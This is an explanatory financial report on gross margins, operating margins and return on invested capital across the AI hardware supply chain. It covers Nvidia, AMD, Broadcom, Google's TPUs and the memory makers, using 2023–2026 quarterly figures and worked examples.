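# Gross margins and return on capital in the AI hardware supply chain

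## What gross margin and return on invested capital measure

AI hardware reaches its users through a chain of companies. One designs the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Others manufacture the chip, supply its memory, link it to other chips by optical fibre, assemble it into a server and rent out time on the server. In late 2026, some of these companies charge several times their costs. The American memory maker Micron kept 87% of its revenue after paying for the goods it sold, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

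That 87% is a gross margin, which measures profit as a share of sales. Return on invested capital, or ROIC, measures profit as a share of the money investors have put into the business. The two measures can rank the same companies in opposite orders.

### Who pays whom

Nvidia, the largest designer of accelerators, leaves the manufacturing to others. According to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), it buys wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung, which are foundries, companies that manufacture other firms' designs. It buys memory from SK hynix, Micron and Samsung. The memory most specific to AI is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM (a computer's fast working memory) mounted beside the accelerator to feed it data quickly. Nvidia pays contractors such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble, test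 and package the finished products. When supply is tight, it may pay premiums or deposits to reserve capacity.

Optical suppliers sell the lasers and modules that turn electrical signals into light, so thousands of accelerators can exchange data over glass fibre. They sell to network equipment makers and data centre operators. Nvidia also sells network equipment, including its Spectrum-6 switches, which it says work with either plug-in optical modules or optics built into the same package as the switch chip.

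The company that pays Nvidia for hardware is often not the one that uses it. Nvidia's *Segment Information* separates direct customers, which include server makers, distributors, cloud providers and some AI developers, from indirect customers, which buy Nvidia's products through a direct customer. In the fiscal year to January 2026, one direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue and another for 14%. Customers headquartered in Taiwan paid Nvidia $42.3 billion that year. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from these customers was for equipment destined for end customers in the United States and Europe.

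Those end customers include the hyperscalers, which are the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. They also include neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out accelerators. AI developers are at the end of the chain. Anthropic, for example, gets Nvidia computing through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and through CoreWeave, according to *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* by the research firm Futurum. By the time a developer pays a cloud provider for an hour of computing, the provider has usually bought the server from an assembler or from Nvidia, and Nvidia has paid the foundry and the memory maker.

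Actual payments don't always follow this order. Some AI developers buy directly from Nvidia instead of going through cloud providers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own accelerators, so they compete with Nvidia as well as buy from it. Nvidia also pays cloud providers, renting computing from them for its own research under multi-year agreements.

### From revenue to return on capital

Gross margin is revenue minus the cost of the goods or services sold, as a share of revenue. That cost includes materials, manufacturing and wear on factories, but not research, sales staff or head office. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to 26 April 2026, gives revenue of $81.6 billion and a cost of revenue of $20.5 billion. The difference, $61.2 billion, is 74.9% of revenue.

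Operating margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting research, sales and administrative expenses from gross profit, but before interest and tax. Nvidia spent $7.6 billion on these expenses, most of it on research and development. Its operating profit was $53.5 billion, a margin of 65.6%.

Net operating profit after tax, or NOPAT, is operating profit less the tax due on it. At the 16.6% rate that Nvidia paid on all its pre-tax income that quarter, NOPAT comes to about $44.7 billion. Nvidia's reported net income was higher, at $58.3 billion, because it included a pre-tax gain of $15.9 billion on shares in other companies. NOPAT excludes that gain because it didn't come from selling chips.

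Invested capital is the money investors have tied up in a company's operations, calculated as operating assets minus operating liabilities. Operating assets include factories, equipment, inventory and unpaid customer bills. Operating liabilities are debts that arise in the ordinary course of business, such as unpaid bills from suppliers. Customer payments received before delivery also create operating liabilities, so they can lower invested capital.

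ROIC is NOPAT divided by invested capital. In April 2026 Nvidia had about $127 billion of operating assets and about $56 billion of operating liabilities, including leases, which left invested capital of about $71 billion. It earned roughly 63% on that capital in three months, though analysts usually quote the ratio for a full year. They also disagree about what to count as invested capital, so an ROIC figure means little without its definition. The $71 billion excludes Nvidia's $133 billion of cash, bonds and shares. Including them raises capital to $204 billion and lowers the quarter's return to 22%.

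Multiplying and dividing by revenue splits ROIC into two parts:

**ROIC = (NOPAT / revenue) × (revenue / invested capital)**

NOPAT over revenue is the after-tax operating margin. Revenue over invested capital is capital turnover, the yearly sales a company gets from each dollar invested in it. A company can reach a high ROIC by earning a lot on each sale or by needing little capital to make its sales.

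Two hypothetical firms each have revenue of $10 billion a year and a tax rate of 20%. Firm A's specialised chips cost $2 billion to make, so its gross margin is 80%. It spends another $3 billion on research, sales and administration, which leaves an operating profit of $5 billion, or $4 billion after tax (NOPAT). Its invested capital is $40 billion, mostly plants still under construction and the premium it paid to acquire a rival. Neither adds depreciation to the cost of goods sold, which keeps the gross margin high. Multiplying Firm A's after-tax margin of 40% by its capital turnover of 0.25 gives an ROIC of 10%.

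Firm B spends $7 billion building equipment that it sells for $10 billion, a gross margin of 30%. Other expenses of $1.75 billion reduce operating profit to $1.25 billion, and NOPAT is $1 billion. Firm B needs only $4 billion of capital because it leases its buildings, holds little stock and collects from customers quickly. Its after-tax margin is 10%, its turnover 2.5 and its ROIC 25%. Firm B earns two and a half times as much as Firm A on each dollar of capital, even though Firm A keeps four times as much of each dollar of sales.

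ROIC is an average over all the capital in a firm. The next factory may earn more or less than the existing ones, so a high ROIC does not by itself justify expansion.

### Why margins do not compare directly across the chain

The largest distortion comes from depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the price of a factory or a server over its years of use. Nvidia's depreciation and amortisation (the same charge for assets such as patents) came to $1.0 billion in the April quarter, about 1.2% of revenue. Nvidia helps pay for chip factories through the price of each wafer, but the factories are on TSMC's balance sheet.

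Memory makers and cloud providers own the expensive equipment they use. Micron (2026) reported capital expenditure of $7.1 billion for the quarter to 28 May 2026, about 17% of that quarter's revenue. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports that CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, against revenue of at most $13.3 billion. Companies record this kind of spending as depreciation over the following years. The yearly charge depends on how long a company estimates the equipment will last. Raising the estimate for servers from four years to six cuts the charge by a third and increases reported profit without changing the cash spent. Some cloud companies also record server depreciation outside the cost of revenue, which raises gross margin but does not change operating margin.

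Accounting rules make designers look better in another way. A designer invests mainly in research, which American rules generally require it to treat as an expense in the year it spends the money. Nvidia's $6.3 billion of research and development in the April quarter therefore neither reduced its gross margin nor added to its invested capital. If Nvidia could record research as an asset, as it does a building, its invested capital would be larger and its ROIC probably lower.

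Server assemblers have the opposite problem, because their revenue includes other companies' margins. Suppose an assembler buys accelerators for $80,000, adds $15,000 of other parts and labour, and sells the server for $100,000. Its gross margin is 5%. If the customer buys the accelerators itself and hands them over for assembly, the assembler does the same work for the same $5,000 profit, but its revenue falls to $20,000 and its gross margin rises to 25%.

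Companies also choose which margin to put first. Korean firms usually lead with operating profit. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports an operating margin of 80% for July to September 2026. Nvidia led with a gross margin of 74.8% for its latest quarter, when its operating margin was 67%. SK hynix's operating margin was therefore 13 points higher than Nvidia's, although the figures the two companies put first differ by only about five points.

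Operating margin excludes interest, which can be a large cost for a company that borrows heavily. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, announced a double-digit adjusted operating margin for the third quarter of 2026, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave hits double-digit margins a quarter ahead of schedule* (2026). An adjusted margin leaves out certain costs that the company chooses. EconoTimes reported that in the same quarter CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion, owed $846 million in net interest and made a net loss of $709 million. ROIC does not count interest as a cost either, because invested capital includes the lenders' money and interest is the lenders' share of the return.

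A company's overall gross margin covers all its products, including those not used for AI. Treating it as an AI margin introduces little error for Nvidia, because data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion of revenue in its latest quarter. The error could be larger for Micron. *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, lists Micron's results by business unit, and about 37% of revenue came from units that serve phones, personal computers, cars and other devices. The unit for phones and personal computers had a gross margin of 90%, the same as the core data-centre unit and higher than the 83% on memory for cloud companies. TSMC makes chips for both Apple and Nvidia, and its published margin covers both.

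Companies' fiscal calendars also differ. Nvidia's fiscal 2027 ends on 31 January 2027, so its third quarter ran from late July to 25 October 2026. That fiscal year has 53 weeks, and the extra week falls in the final quarter, which would raise that quarter's revenue by about 8% even if weekly sales were flat. Micron's fiscal 2026 ended on 3 September 2026. An offset of a few weeks matters when margins change quickly. Micron's adjusted gross margin rose from 45.7% to 87.0% in a year.

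Exchange rates somewhat distort these figures. TSMC (2026) based its margin forecast for July to September on a rate of 32 New Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. Its revenue for that quarter rose 50.9% from a year earlier in New Taiwan dollars but 41.2% in US dollars, according to the Korean news report *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026).

### Scarcity rent and lasting advantage

You can't tell from a gross margin how long the profit will last, even if the margin is perfectly comparable with other firms'. Investors supply capital only if they expect a return that makes up for the risk, and economists call the minimum they will accept the normal return. If the normal return for Firm A is 10% a year, Firm A earns nothing above it, despite its 80% gross margin.

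Scarcity rent is the extra profit, above a normal return, that sellers earn only while supply cannot meet demand. Suppose a memory module costs $20 to make, including a normal return on the factory, and buyers want more modules than factories can produce. Sellers can raise the price until enough buyers drop out, say at $100. The extra $80 is scarcity rent. It shrinks once new factories open and sellers have to compete for customers again.

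A lasting advantage protects profit even when rivals have plenty of capacity. A company may have lower production costs than its rivals, or its customers may find it expensive to switch. Nvidia says more than 7.5 million developers use its software tools, chiefly CUDA, its system for programming GPUs. A customer whose programs depend on CUDA has to rewrite or at least retest them before moving to another company's chip, and may pay more for Nvidia's chips to avoid that work.

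Profit is scarcity rent if the price would fall once competitors could build all the capacity they wanted, and it reflects a real advantage if the price would hold. This distinction doesn't depend on how long the profit lasts. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to persist through 2030, Nam reported, but profit that depends on the shortage would still be scarcity rent then. Similarly, a technical lead is a real advantage even if a rival catches up in two years. A company can earn both kinds of profit on the same chip, and its gross margin combines them in one number.

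For the latest quarter that each company had reported by early December 2026, the margins were as follows.

| Layer | Company | Quarter | Gross margin | Operating margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | TSMC | July–September 2026 | 66.4% | 58.7% | 박 |
| Memory | Micron | To 3 September 2026 | 87.0% (adjusted) | 82.3% (adjusted) | 财联社 |
| Memory | SK hynix | July–September 2026 | – | 80% | Nam |
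| Accelerator designer | Nvidia | To 25 October 2026 | 74.8% | 67% | Nvidia |
| Cloud provider | CoreWeave | July–September 2026 | – | Double digits (adjusted) | 24/7 Wall St. |

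## Accelerator designers: Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom

Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8%, which means it charges about four times what its products cost it. It owns no chip factories, so most of that cost is what it pays other companies.

### What a designer without factories pays for

Nvidia's cost of revenue includes finished wafers, memory, circuit boards and packaging (mounting the processor and its memory close together on a shared base). It also includes assembly, testing, chips that fail the tests, shipping, tariffs, warranty repairs and write-downs, which are charges a company takes when inventory it holds or has promised to buy is no longer worth the price.

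The cost of designing a chip counts as research spending, along with engineers' pay, prototypes and their computers. Nvidia spent $4.7 billion on research and development in the quarter to 26 October 2025, or 8.3% of revenue (Nvidia, 2025). Counting that spending as a cost of revenue would have reduced the quarter's gross margin from 73% to 65%.

Designing a chip costs Nvidia about the same however many it sells, so rapid growth helps the operating margin more than the gross margin. Between the autumn quarters of 2025 and 2026, Nvidia's revenue rose by 103% and its operating expenses by 57%, so operating expenses fell from 10.2% of revenue to 7.9%.

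When sales fall, a designer can order fewer wafers, so its costs fall roughly in line with its sales. Its main exposure is to the components it already holds or has agreed to buy. A memory maker, by contrast, still has to depreciate a half-empty plant, which lowers its gross margin.

Nvidia increasingly sells whole racks instead of separate chips. Its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 GPUs with central processors (CPUs) and network equipment in one cabinet. Suppose a GPU costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, a margin of 75%. In a rack, the same GPU might come with other parts that cost the designer $12,000 and sell for $20,000. Gross profit rises from $30,000 to $38,000, but the margin falls to 63% because the designer earns less profit per dollar of sales on the extra parts.

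Racks don't have to lower the margin this much. Nvidia designs many of the other rack parts itself, including the CPUs and network chips, and can charge for that work. Its gross margin was 75.0% in the quarter to July 2026, when the previous generation, Blackwell, made up most of its revenue. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes the increase from a year earlier to sales of Blackwell Ultra, the later version of Blackwell.

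Selling more of the system can also raise gross profit while gross margin falls. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) puts the revenue the company can earn from a one-gigawatt data centre at about $18 billion with the Hopper generation, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. The Blackwell site would bring in about $19 billion of gross profit at a 75% margin, while the Vera Rubin site would bring in $29 billion even at 72.5%, the middle of the range Nvidia forecasts for its next fiscal year.

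### Nvidia's margin since 2024

The table gives selected quarters under GAAP, the standard American accounting rules. The April 2025 row is Nvidia's half-year totals minus the July quarter. The last row uses the November 2026 forecast in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, and its operating profit is calculated from that forecast.

| Quarter to | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating income | Operating margin |
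|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% | $21.9 billion | 62.3% |
| 27 April 2025 | $44.1 billion | 60.5% | $21.6 billion | 49.1% |
| 27 July 2025 | $46.7 billion | 72.4% | $28.4 billion | 60.8% |
| 26 October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% | $36.0 billion | 63.2% |
| 26 April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 74.9% | $53.5 billion | 65.6% |
| 26 July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% | $63.7 billion | 66.2% |
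| 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | $77.5 billion | 66.9% |
| 31 January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | 71–72% | about $82 billion | about 63% |

Nvidia's low gross margin in the April 2025 quarter came mostly from one write-down. The American government had begun to require a licence for exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 stock and purchase obligations, equal to about 10% of the quarter's revenue. Without the charge, the gross margin would have been about 71%.

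Nvidia recovered part of the write-down in the following quarter, when it sold about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the earlier charge. The reversal added about 0.4 points to its gross margin (Nvidia, 2025).

Smaller write-downs are routine. According to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's quarterly filing, inventory provisions were $378 million in the quarter to October 2025, about 0.7% of revenue. They totaled $3.6 billion in the first nine months of that fiscal year, up from $876 million a year earlier.

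Even without the H20 charge, Nvidia's gross margin in April 2025 was almost four points lower than in October 2024. Nvidia was increasing production of Blackwell at the time. Early in a product's life, more units fail their tests and assembly takes longer, so each working unit costs more. S&P Global reported in 2025 that Nvidia expected a margin in the mid-70s once Blackwell was in full production. The margin had reached 74.9% by spring 2026.

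Nvidia's gross margin fell less when Vera Rubin launched. The product brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026), while the company's gross margin fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Nvidia had forecast a margin of 74%, and 财联社 attributes the better result to the mix of products sold. A larger decline is expected in the quarter ending January 2027, when Vera Rubin should also make up more of sales. Nvidia attributes that decline to memory prices, but some of it could come from the new product.

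### How memory costs reach the margin

In November 2025 Nvidia aimed to hold its gross margin in the mid-70s through the next fiscal year, according to Alpha Spread. It lowered that expectation on 26 August 2026. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and since November also interim chief executive, told analysts that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. She forecast a low of 71% to 72% in the quarter to January 2027, then 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, which begins in February. Nvidia repeated both ranges in November.

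A fall in gross margin from 74.8% to 71.5% raises the cost of each $100 of sales from $25.20 to $28.50, or by 13%. On quarterly revenue of $130 billion, it reduces gross profit by about $4.3 billion.

Nvidia has told customers that it will raise prices. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports increases of more than 15% on AI servers in some cases, which it links to memory. Kress said the higher prices take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028. The gross margin forecast for that year is still two or three points below the recent level. However, raising prices by exactly the amount of an added cost would preserve gross profit in dollars but lower the margin percentage.

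Kress also argued that the memory shortage, unlike an ordinary rise in costs, comes from the same demand that drives Nvidia's sales. That is a fair reason to expect high revenue, but it doesn't make memory cheaper, and more of what customers pay for a server now goes to the memory makers.

Inventory accounting explains why the cost comes before the price rise. When Nvidia buys a memory chip, it records the purchase price on its balance sheet as inventory. That amount becomes part of the cost of revenue only when Nvidia sells the finished product, which may be months later.

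Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory on 26 July 2026, up from $25.8 billion three months earlier and about $15 billion a year earlier. Raw materials and unfinished products made up 78% of it, compared with 42% a year earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite*). Their value roughly quadrupled over the year, from about $6 billion to about $25 billion.

Nvidia's cost of revenue in the next quarter was about $29 billion, slightly less than its July inventory. If it used components in the order they arrived, most of those it bought from August onwards would reach the income statement in the quarter after October. That quarter has the lowest forecast margin and is the last before customers pay the new prices.

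Nvidia says it was building up stock for the launch of Vera Rubin, which would require more parts and unfinished racks even at stable prices, so the inventory figures do not measure the memory price increase. Hsiao interprets the change as both a commitment to scarce memory and a cost that Nvidia will absorb before its own prices rise. The stock could also lose value, a risk that the H20 exposed. Nvidia could have to write some of it down if customers delay their orders or a newer system replaces Vera Rubin early. Its purchase commitments, mainly for memory, extend that risk well beyond the stock it already holds.

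### AMD's and Broadcom's margins

AMD is Nvidia's main rival in data-centre GPUs. Broadcom mostly helps large customers turn their own accelerator designs into finished chips, and also sells network chips and business software. The figures below for both companies are from late 2025. Each has reported several quarters since, and memory has become much more expensive, so the figures show how the companies compared a year ago, not what they earn now.

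For July to September 2025, AMD reported revenue of $9.2 billion and a gross margin of 52%, or 54% after its usual adjustments. Nvidia's adjusted margin in nearly the same quarter was 73.6%. Part of the 20-point gap comes from AMD's processors for personal computers and game consoles, where customers are more sensitive to price. Data centres brought in a little under half of AMD's revenue. But AMD's management has said that its data-centre GPUs earn less than the company's average gross margin.

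To persuade customers to switch from Nvidia, AMD can offer a lower price or more memory per chip, but either reduces its margin. In October 2025 it also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages, as OpenAI deploys AMD's accelerators and AMD's share price reaches set targets. Companies generally deduct such payments to customers from revenue, so they work much like a discount.

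AMD also has to fund a similar range of research from smaller sales. It spent about $2.1 billion on research and development in that quarter, or 23% of revenue. Nvidia spent more than twice as much, but this was only 8.3% of its revenue. AMD would therefore have a much lower operating margin than Nvidia even if their gross margins were equal.

The export rules that hurt Nvidia in 2025 also hurt AMD, which took about $800 million of charges on its MI308 accelerator in the second quarter. The charges lowered AMD's gross margin by about ten points, to 40%. Nvidia's H20 charge had lowered its margin by almost exactly as much, although AMD's quarterly revenue was less than a fifth of Nvidia's.

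Broadcom's adjusted gross margin was 77.9% for the quarter to 2 November 2025, higher than Nvidia's. This overstates its margin on accelerators, because nearly 40% of its revenue came from software, which had a gross margin of about 93%. The gross margin of its chip business, which includes network chips and other products as well as custom accelerators, was about 68%. Broadcom doesn't publish a separate margin for accelerators, but it has told investors that they have lower margins than its other chips, so their margin was below 68%.

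Broadcom has less power to set these prices because the customer owns much of the design. A customer that knows roughly what the wafers and memory cost, and could take its next design to another company, will not pay a fourfold markup. But Broadcom also needs to spend less on software and on finding buyers, since a single customer commits to large volumes before production starts.

Selling racks lowers Broadcom's gross margin further. In December 2025 the company disclosed $21 billion of orders from Anthropic for racks built around Google's TPU. Broadcom buys many of the parts in these racks from other companies and passes on their cost with little markup. It told investors to expect a lower gross margin but more profit in dollars as shipments grew.

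### What Google saves by designing its own accelerator

Google has used its own TPUs for more than a decade, with Broadcom as its main partner for most of that time. Google decides how the chip should work. Broadcom turns that into a layout that a foundry can manufacture, supplies the circuits that move data on and off the chip, and manages production. Google therefore pays Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's higher one, but it still pays the margins of the other suppliers, including TSMC and the memory makers.

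The saving can be large. In a hypothetical example, an accelerator costs $10,000 to manufacture, so a seller with a 75% gross margin charges $40,000 for it and one with a 50% margin charges $20,000. If Google had to spend $3 billion on design and software for each generation, it would recover the money after 150,000 chips, provided that its chip does as much work as the one it replaces. A company that needs only 20,000 chips would spend $3 billion to save $400 million, which is why only very large buyers design accelerators.

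The result depends heavily on the custom chip's performance. If it does only three-quarters of the work of an Nvidia chip, Google needs four of them to replace three of Nvidia's. The saving per Nvidia chip replaced then falls from $20,000 to about $13,300, and Google has to buy 300,000 of its own chips to break even.

Power and buildings add to the cost of weak performance. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said on Nvidia's August call that a one-gigawatt data centre now costs about $60 billion, of which Nvidia's products can account for $40 billion. If custom accelerators cost half as much, the site costs $40 billion, a saving of one-third. But if they produce less than two-thirds as much computing from the same gigawatt, each unit of computing costs more than it would with Nvidia's equipment. Design costs raise that threshold, as does a shortage of electricity,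 because Google cannot simply build a second site to make up the difference.

Designing its own chip also exposes Google to risks that Nvidia would otherwise carry. Google has to forecast demand years ahead and compete with Nvidia to reserve wafers, packaging and memory, either directly or through Broadcom. A serious design error could delay the chips for a data centre that is already built. Google's engineers also have to write and maintain the software that runs models on the TPU. If demand changes, Google can rent TPUs to cloud customers, but fewer outside developers know how to program TPUs than Nvidia's GPUs.

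Huang made a similar case against custom chips in general when an analyst pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which Nvidia has invested in, were designing their own. OpenAI had just announced a chip called Jalapeño and compared it favourably with Blackwell. Huang said many custom chips were built for inference (running a finished model) in one cloud or one service. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the description does not fit the TPU, which Google uses to both train and run its Gemini models. Anthropic also uses TPUs.

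Hyperscalers that design their own accelerators still buy Nvidia's. Amazon makes its own Trainium chips, yet in August 2026 it agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Google offers Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to its cloud customers, many of whom already have software written for Nvidia GPUs. A hyperscaler can use its own chip for large, predictable workloads that it controls and buy GPUs for the rest. Having that alternative limits what Nvidia can charge for the predictable workloads.

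### Why customers pay Nvidia's prices

A customer compares Nvidia's price with the cost of getting the same work done another way. Software raises that cost because hardware may sit idle while engineers adapt programs written for CUDA. If a customer expects to use $1 billion of accelerators for five years, a three-month delay would waste about $50 million of their value, before counting engineers' pay or lost sales. A rival would have to offer a discount of more than $50 million to win the order.

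Wide software support also makes the hardware more useful to a later owner or renter. Nvidia argues that the same system can prepare data, train a model and run it, and that it works with every major model. A cloud provider that loses one customer can therefore rent the machines to another, which makes lenders more willing to finance them. 财联社 reported that Kress said in November that rentals of some Hopper GPUs were renewing at up to twice their original price. That supports the claim that old GPUs remain useful, though rents for almost any working accelerator would rise during a shortage.

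Nvidia also sells networking equipment, which makes its GPUs worth more. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so thousands of chips divide the work and exchange their results many times a second. If the connections are slow, the chips spend part of their time waiting. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, lets the 72 GPUs in a rack exchange data much faster than they could over an ordinary network. Rivals can copy a fast processor more easily than a whole system of processors, connections and the software that coordinates them.

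Nvidia has also started to earn money from its competitors' chips. Its NVLink Fusion programme lets companies connect custom accelerators to Nvidia's racks. TechPowerUp lists an expanded partnership with the chip designer MediaTek for this purpose. A customer that replaces Nvidia's GPUs may still buy its connections, and possibly its CPUs and switches.

System design matters most where electricity is scarce. An operator with a fixed power supply may pay more for a rack that gives it more computing to sell per gigawatt. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin's output per megawatt is 30 times that of Blackwell Ultra, though the gain will vary with the model and how the customer runs it. Even a much smaller gain would justify the 60% rise in Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt, from $25 billion to $40 billion.

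Many buyers also lack the staff to combine parts from several suppliers. Nvidia reports its sales to hyperscalers separately from those to a group that includes neoclouds, industrial companies and government-backed projects. This second group paid Nvidia $47 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 44% of its data-centre revenue. Few of these buyers could credibly threaten to design their own chip, so Nvidia has a stronger bargaining position with them than with Google or Amazon.

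Nvidia's supply adds to its pricing power because rivals need the same wafers, packaging and memory. In August it said customers' plans would allow its revenue to double in fiscal 2028, but it had components for growth of only about 70%. It raised that forecast to 75% in November (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). A buyer that rejects Nvidia's price may not be able to get enough accelerators from a competitor either.

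Nvidia has more orders than it can fill. 财联社 reports that it charges customers uniform prices and gives priority to those whose data centres and funding are ready, rather than selling to the highest bidder. Some customers would presumably pay more, so Nvidia's margin may be lower than the shortage would allow. But the policy also benefits Nvidia commercially, because accelerators go to sites that can switch them on and smaller customers survive to buy the next generation. Nvidia said that it might adjust its prices if competition changed.

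Gross margin also leaves out some of what Nvidia does to secure sales at these prices. In the quarter to July 2026, it gave certain large customers longer to pay, and the average time it waited for payment rose from 45 days to 60. Customers' unpaid bills reached $63.1 billion. Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in AI developers and agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a campus that OpenAI will use. It expects AI developers that rely on its financial support to account for about a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. A customer that receives credit or investment can afford a higher price than it could pay alone. If such a customer fails, most of the loss will appear outside the cost of revenue, and the gross margin on the original sale will still be about 75%.

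## Memory makers: SK hynix, Micron, Samsung and Sandisk

Higher memory prices are reducing Nvidia's margin and have made its memory suppliers more profitable than Nvidia. SK hynix's operating margin has reached 80%, but three years earlier the company was losing about 20 won on every 100 won of sales.

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's DRAM and almost all of its HBM. They also make NAND, the flash memory that keeps data when the power is off. Sandisk, which separated from Western Digital in 2025, makes NAND and storage drives but no DRAM.

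The table gives operating margins for July to September, or for Micron's quarter ending around the start of September.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | −20% | 47% | 80% |
| Micron | −37% | 32% | 81% |
| Samsung's chip division | −23% | 21% | 72% |

SK hynix had an operating loss of 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023 and an operating profit of 11.4 trillion in the same quarter of 2025. In the 2026 quarter it earned 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, Nam reported. Micron's operating profit in its latest quarter was $43.8 billion, according to *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026). Samsung's chip division earned 7.0 trillion won in the third quarter of 2025, PhoneArena reported, and 106.5 trillion a year later, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Together the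 three companies made about $186 billion of operating profit in their latest quarters, 2.4 times as much as Nvidia, though part of it came from memory for phones, computers and cars.

### Why a price change falls almost wholly on profit

A memory maker has to pay for its factory whether or not the factory is busy. In the nine months to May 2026, Micron recorded $6.9 billion of depreciation and amortisation, equal to 37% of its cost of goods sold, although some of that charge was for research. Engineers' pay and the upkeep of clean rooms also change little with output. The costs of blank wafers, gases, chemicals and some of the electricity do vary with output, but higher memory prices don't raise any of these costs.

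Suppose a memory chip costs $6 to make, including the factory, staff, materials and power. At a price of $10, the gross profit is $4 and the gross margin is 40%. If the price triples to $30 and the unit cost stays at $6, the gross profit rises sixfold to $24, while the margin doubles to 80%.

If the price falls from $10 to $5 instead, the maker loses $1 on each chip, a margin of −20%. It still has a reason to keep the factory running, because each chip sells for $3 more than its materials and power cost. Closing the line would save $2 a chip but leave the $4 factory cost, so the loss would grow from $1 to $4. Halving output would raise the unit cost to $10, because the factory's cost would be spread over half as many chips. Every maker faces this calculation in a glut, so production tends to continue for some time after prices fall below full cost.

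Micron's accounts look much like the example. Its revenue rose from $9.3 billion in the quarter to May 2025 to $41.5 billion a year later, while its cost of goods sold rose from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion. About 98% of the extra revenue became gross profit. *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026) attributes the May 2026 results to high prices and operating leverage, meaning that profit grows faster than revenue when many costs are fixed.

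SK hynix's total operating costs (revenue minus operating profit) grew faster, rising 63% from 13.1 trillion won in the 2025 quarter to 21.3 trillion in the 2026 quarter. But in 2025 SK hynix agreed to pay staff a tenth of its operating profit as bonuses. If it charged the whole bonus to the quarter in which it earned the profit, the agreement would account for about 7 trillion of the 8 trillion won increase.

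A very high gross margin is a poor guide to how much profit a company could lose if prices fell. If Micron's prices halved and its costs didn't change, its gross margin would fall from 87% to 74%, about the same as Nvidia's, but its gross profit would fall by 57%.

### Why memory prices move so far

Most DRAM chips follow published industry standards, so a server maker can replace Samsung's memory with Micron's once it has tested both. Nothing like Nvidia's CUDA software ties buyers to one supplier. In a glut, a maker that asks for more than its rivals loses the order. In a shortage, buyers that can't get memory from one maker bid for another's, which raises the price for everyone.

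Neither memory makers nor their customers can adjust quickly. A new factory takes years to build, and a company that has paid for accelerators and a building will not leave them idle to save on memory. If buyers cut their purchases by only 1% for every 10% rise in price, a 5% shortage means the price has to rise by about half before demand falls to match supply.

The same mechanism produced the losses of 2023. Sales of phones and computers had fallen after the pandemic, and customers used up the memory they already held before buying more. In the quarter to early March 2023, Micron wrote down $1.4 billion of inventory on revenue of $3.7 billion, and its gross margin was −33%. Without the write-down, it would have been about 6%. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) reported that customer inventories were already falling in several markets.

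A write-down also raises later reported margins, because the company records a lower cost when it sells the written-down inventory. Some of Micron's margin improvement in the following quarters therefore came from costs it had already recorded in the slump.

By September 2023, Micron believed prices had bottomed out. Its *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) attribute this to industry-wide supply cuts, growing demand and lower customer inventories. Memory makers had by then accepted higher unit costs to end the glut. Micron expected record industry revenue in 2025 with "more normalized levels of profitability", a forecast that proved far too cautious.

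Prices then rose steeply. The average price of a common eight-gigabit chip of DDR4, an older DRAM standard for computers, was about $6 in September 2025. It rose from $13 in March 2026 to $26 in September 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다[종합]*. Over the same six months, the price of a standard NAND chip rose 73%, from $17.73 to $30.61.

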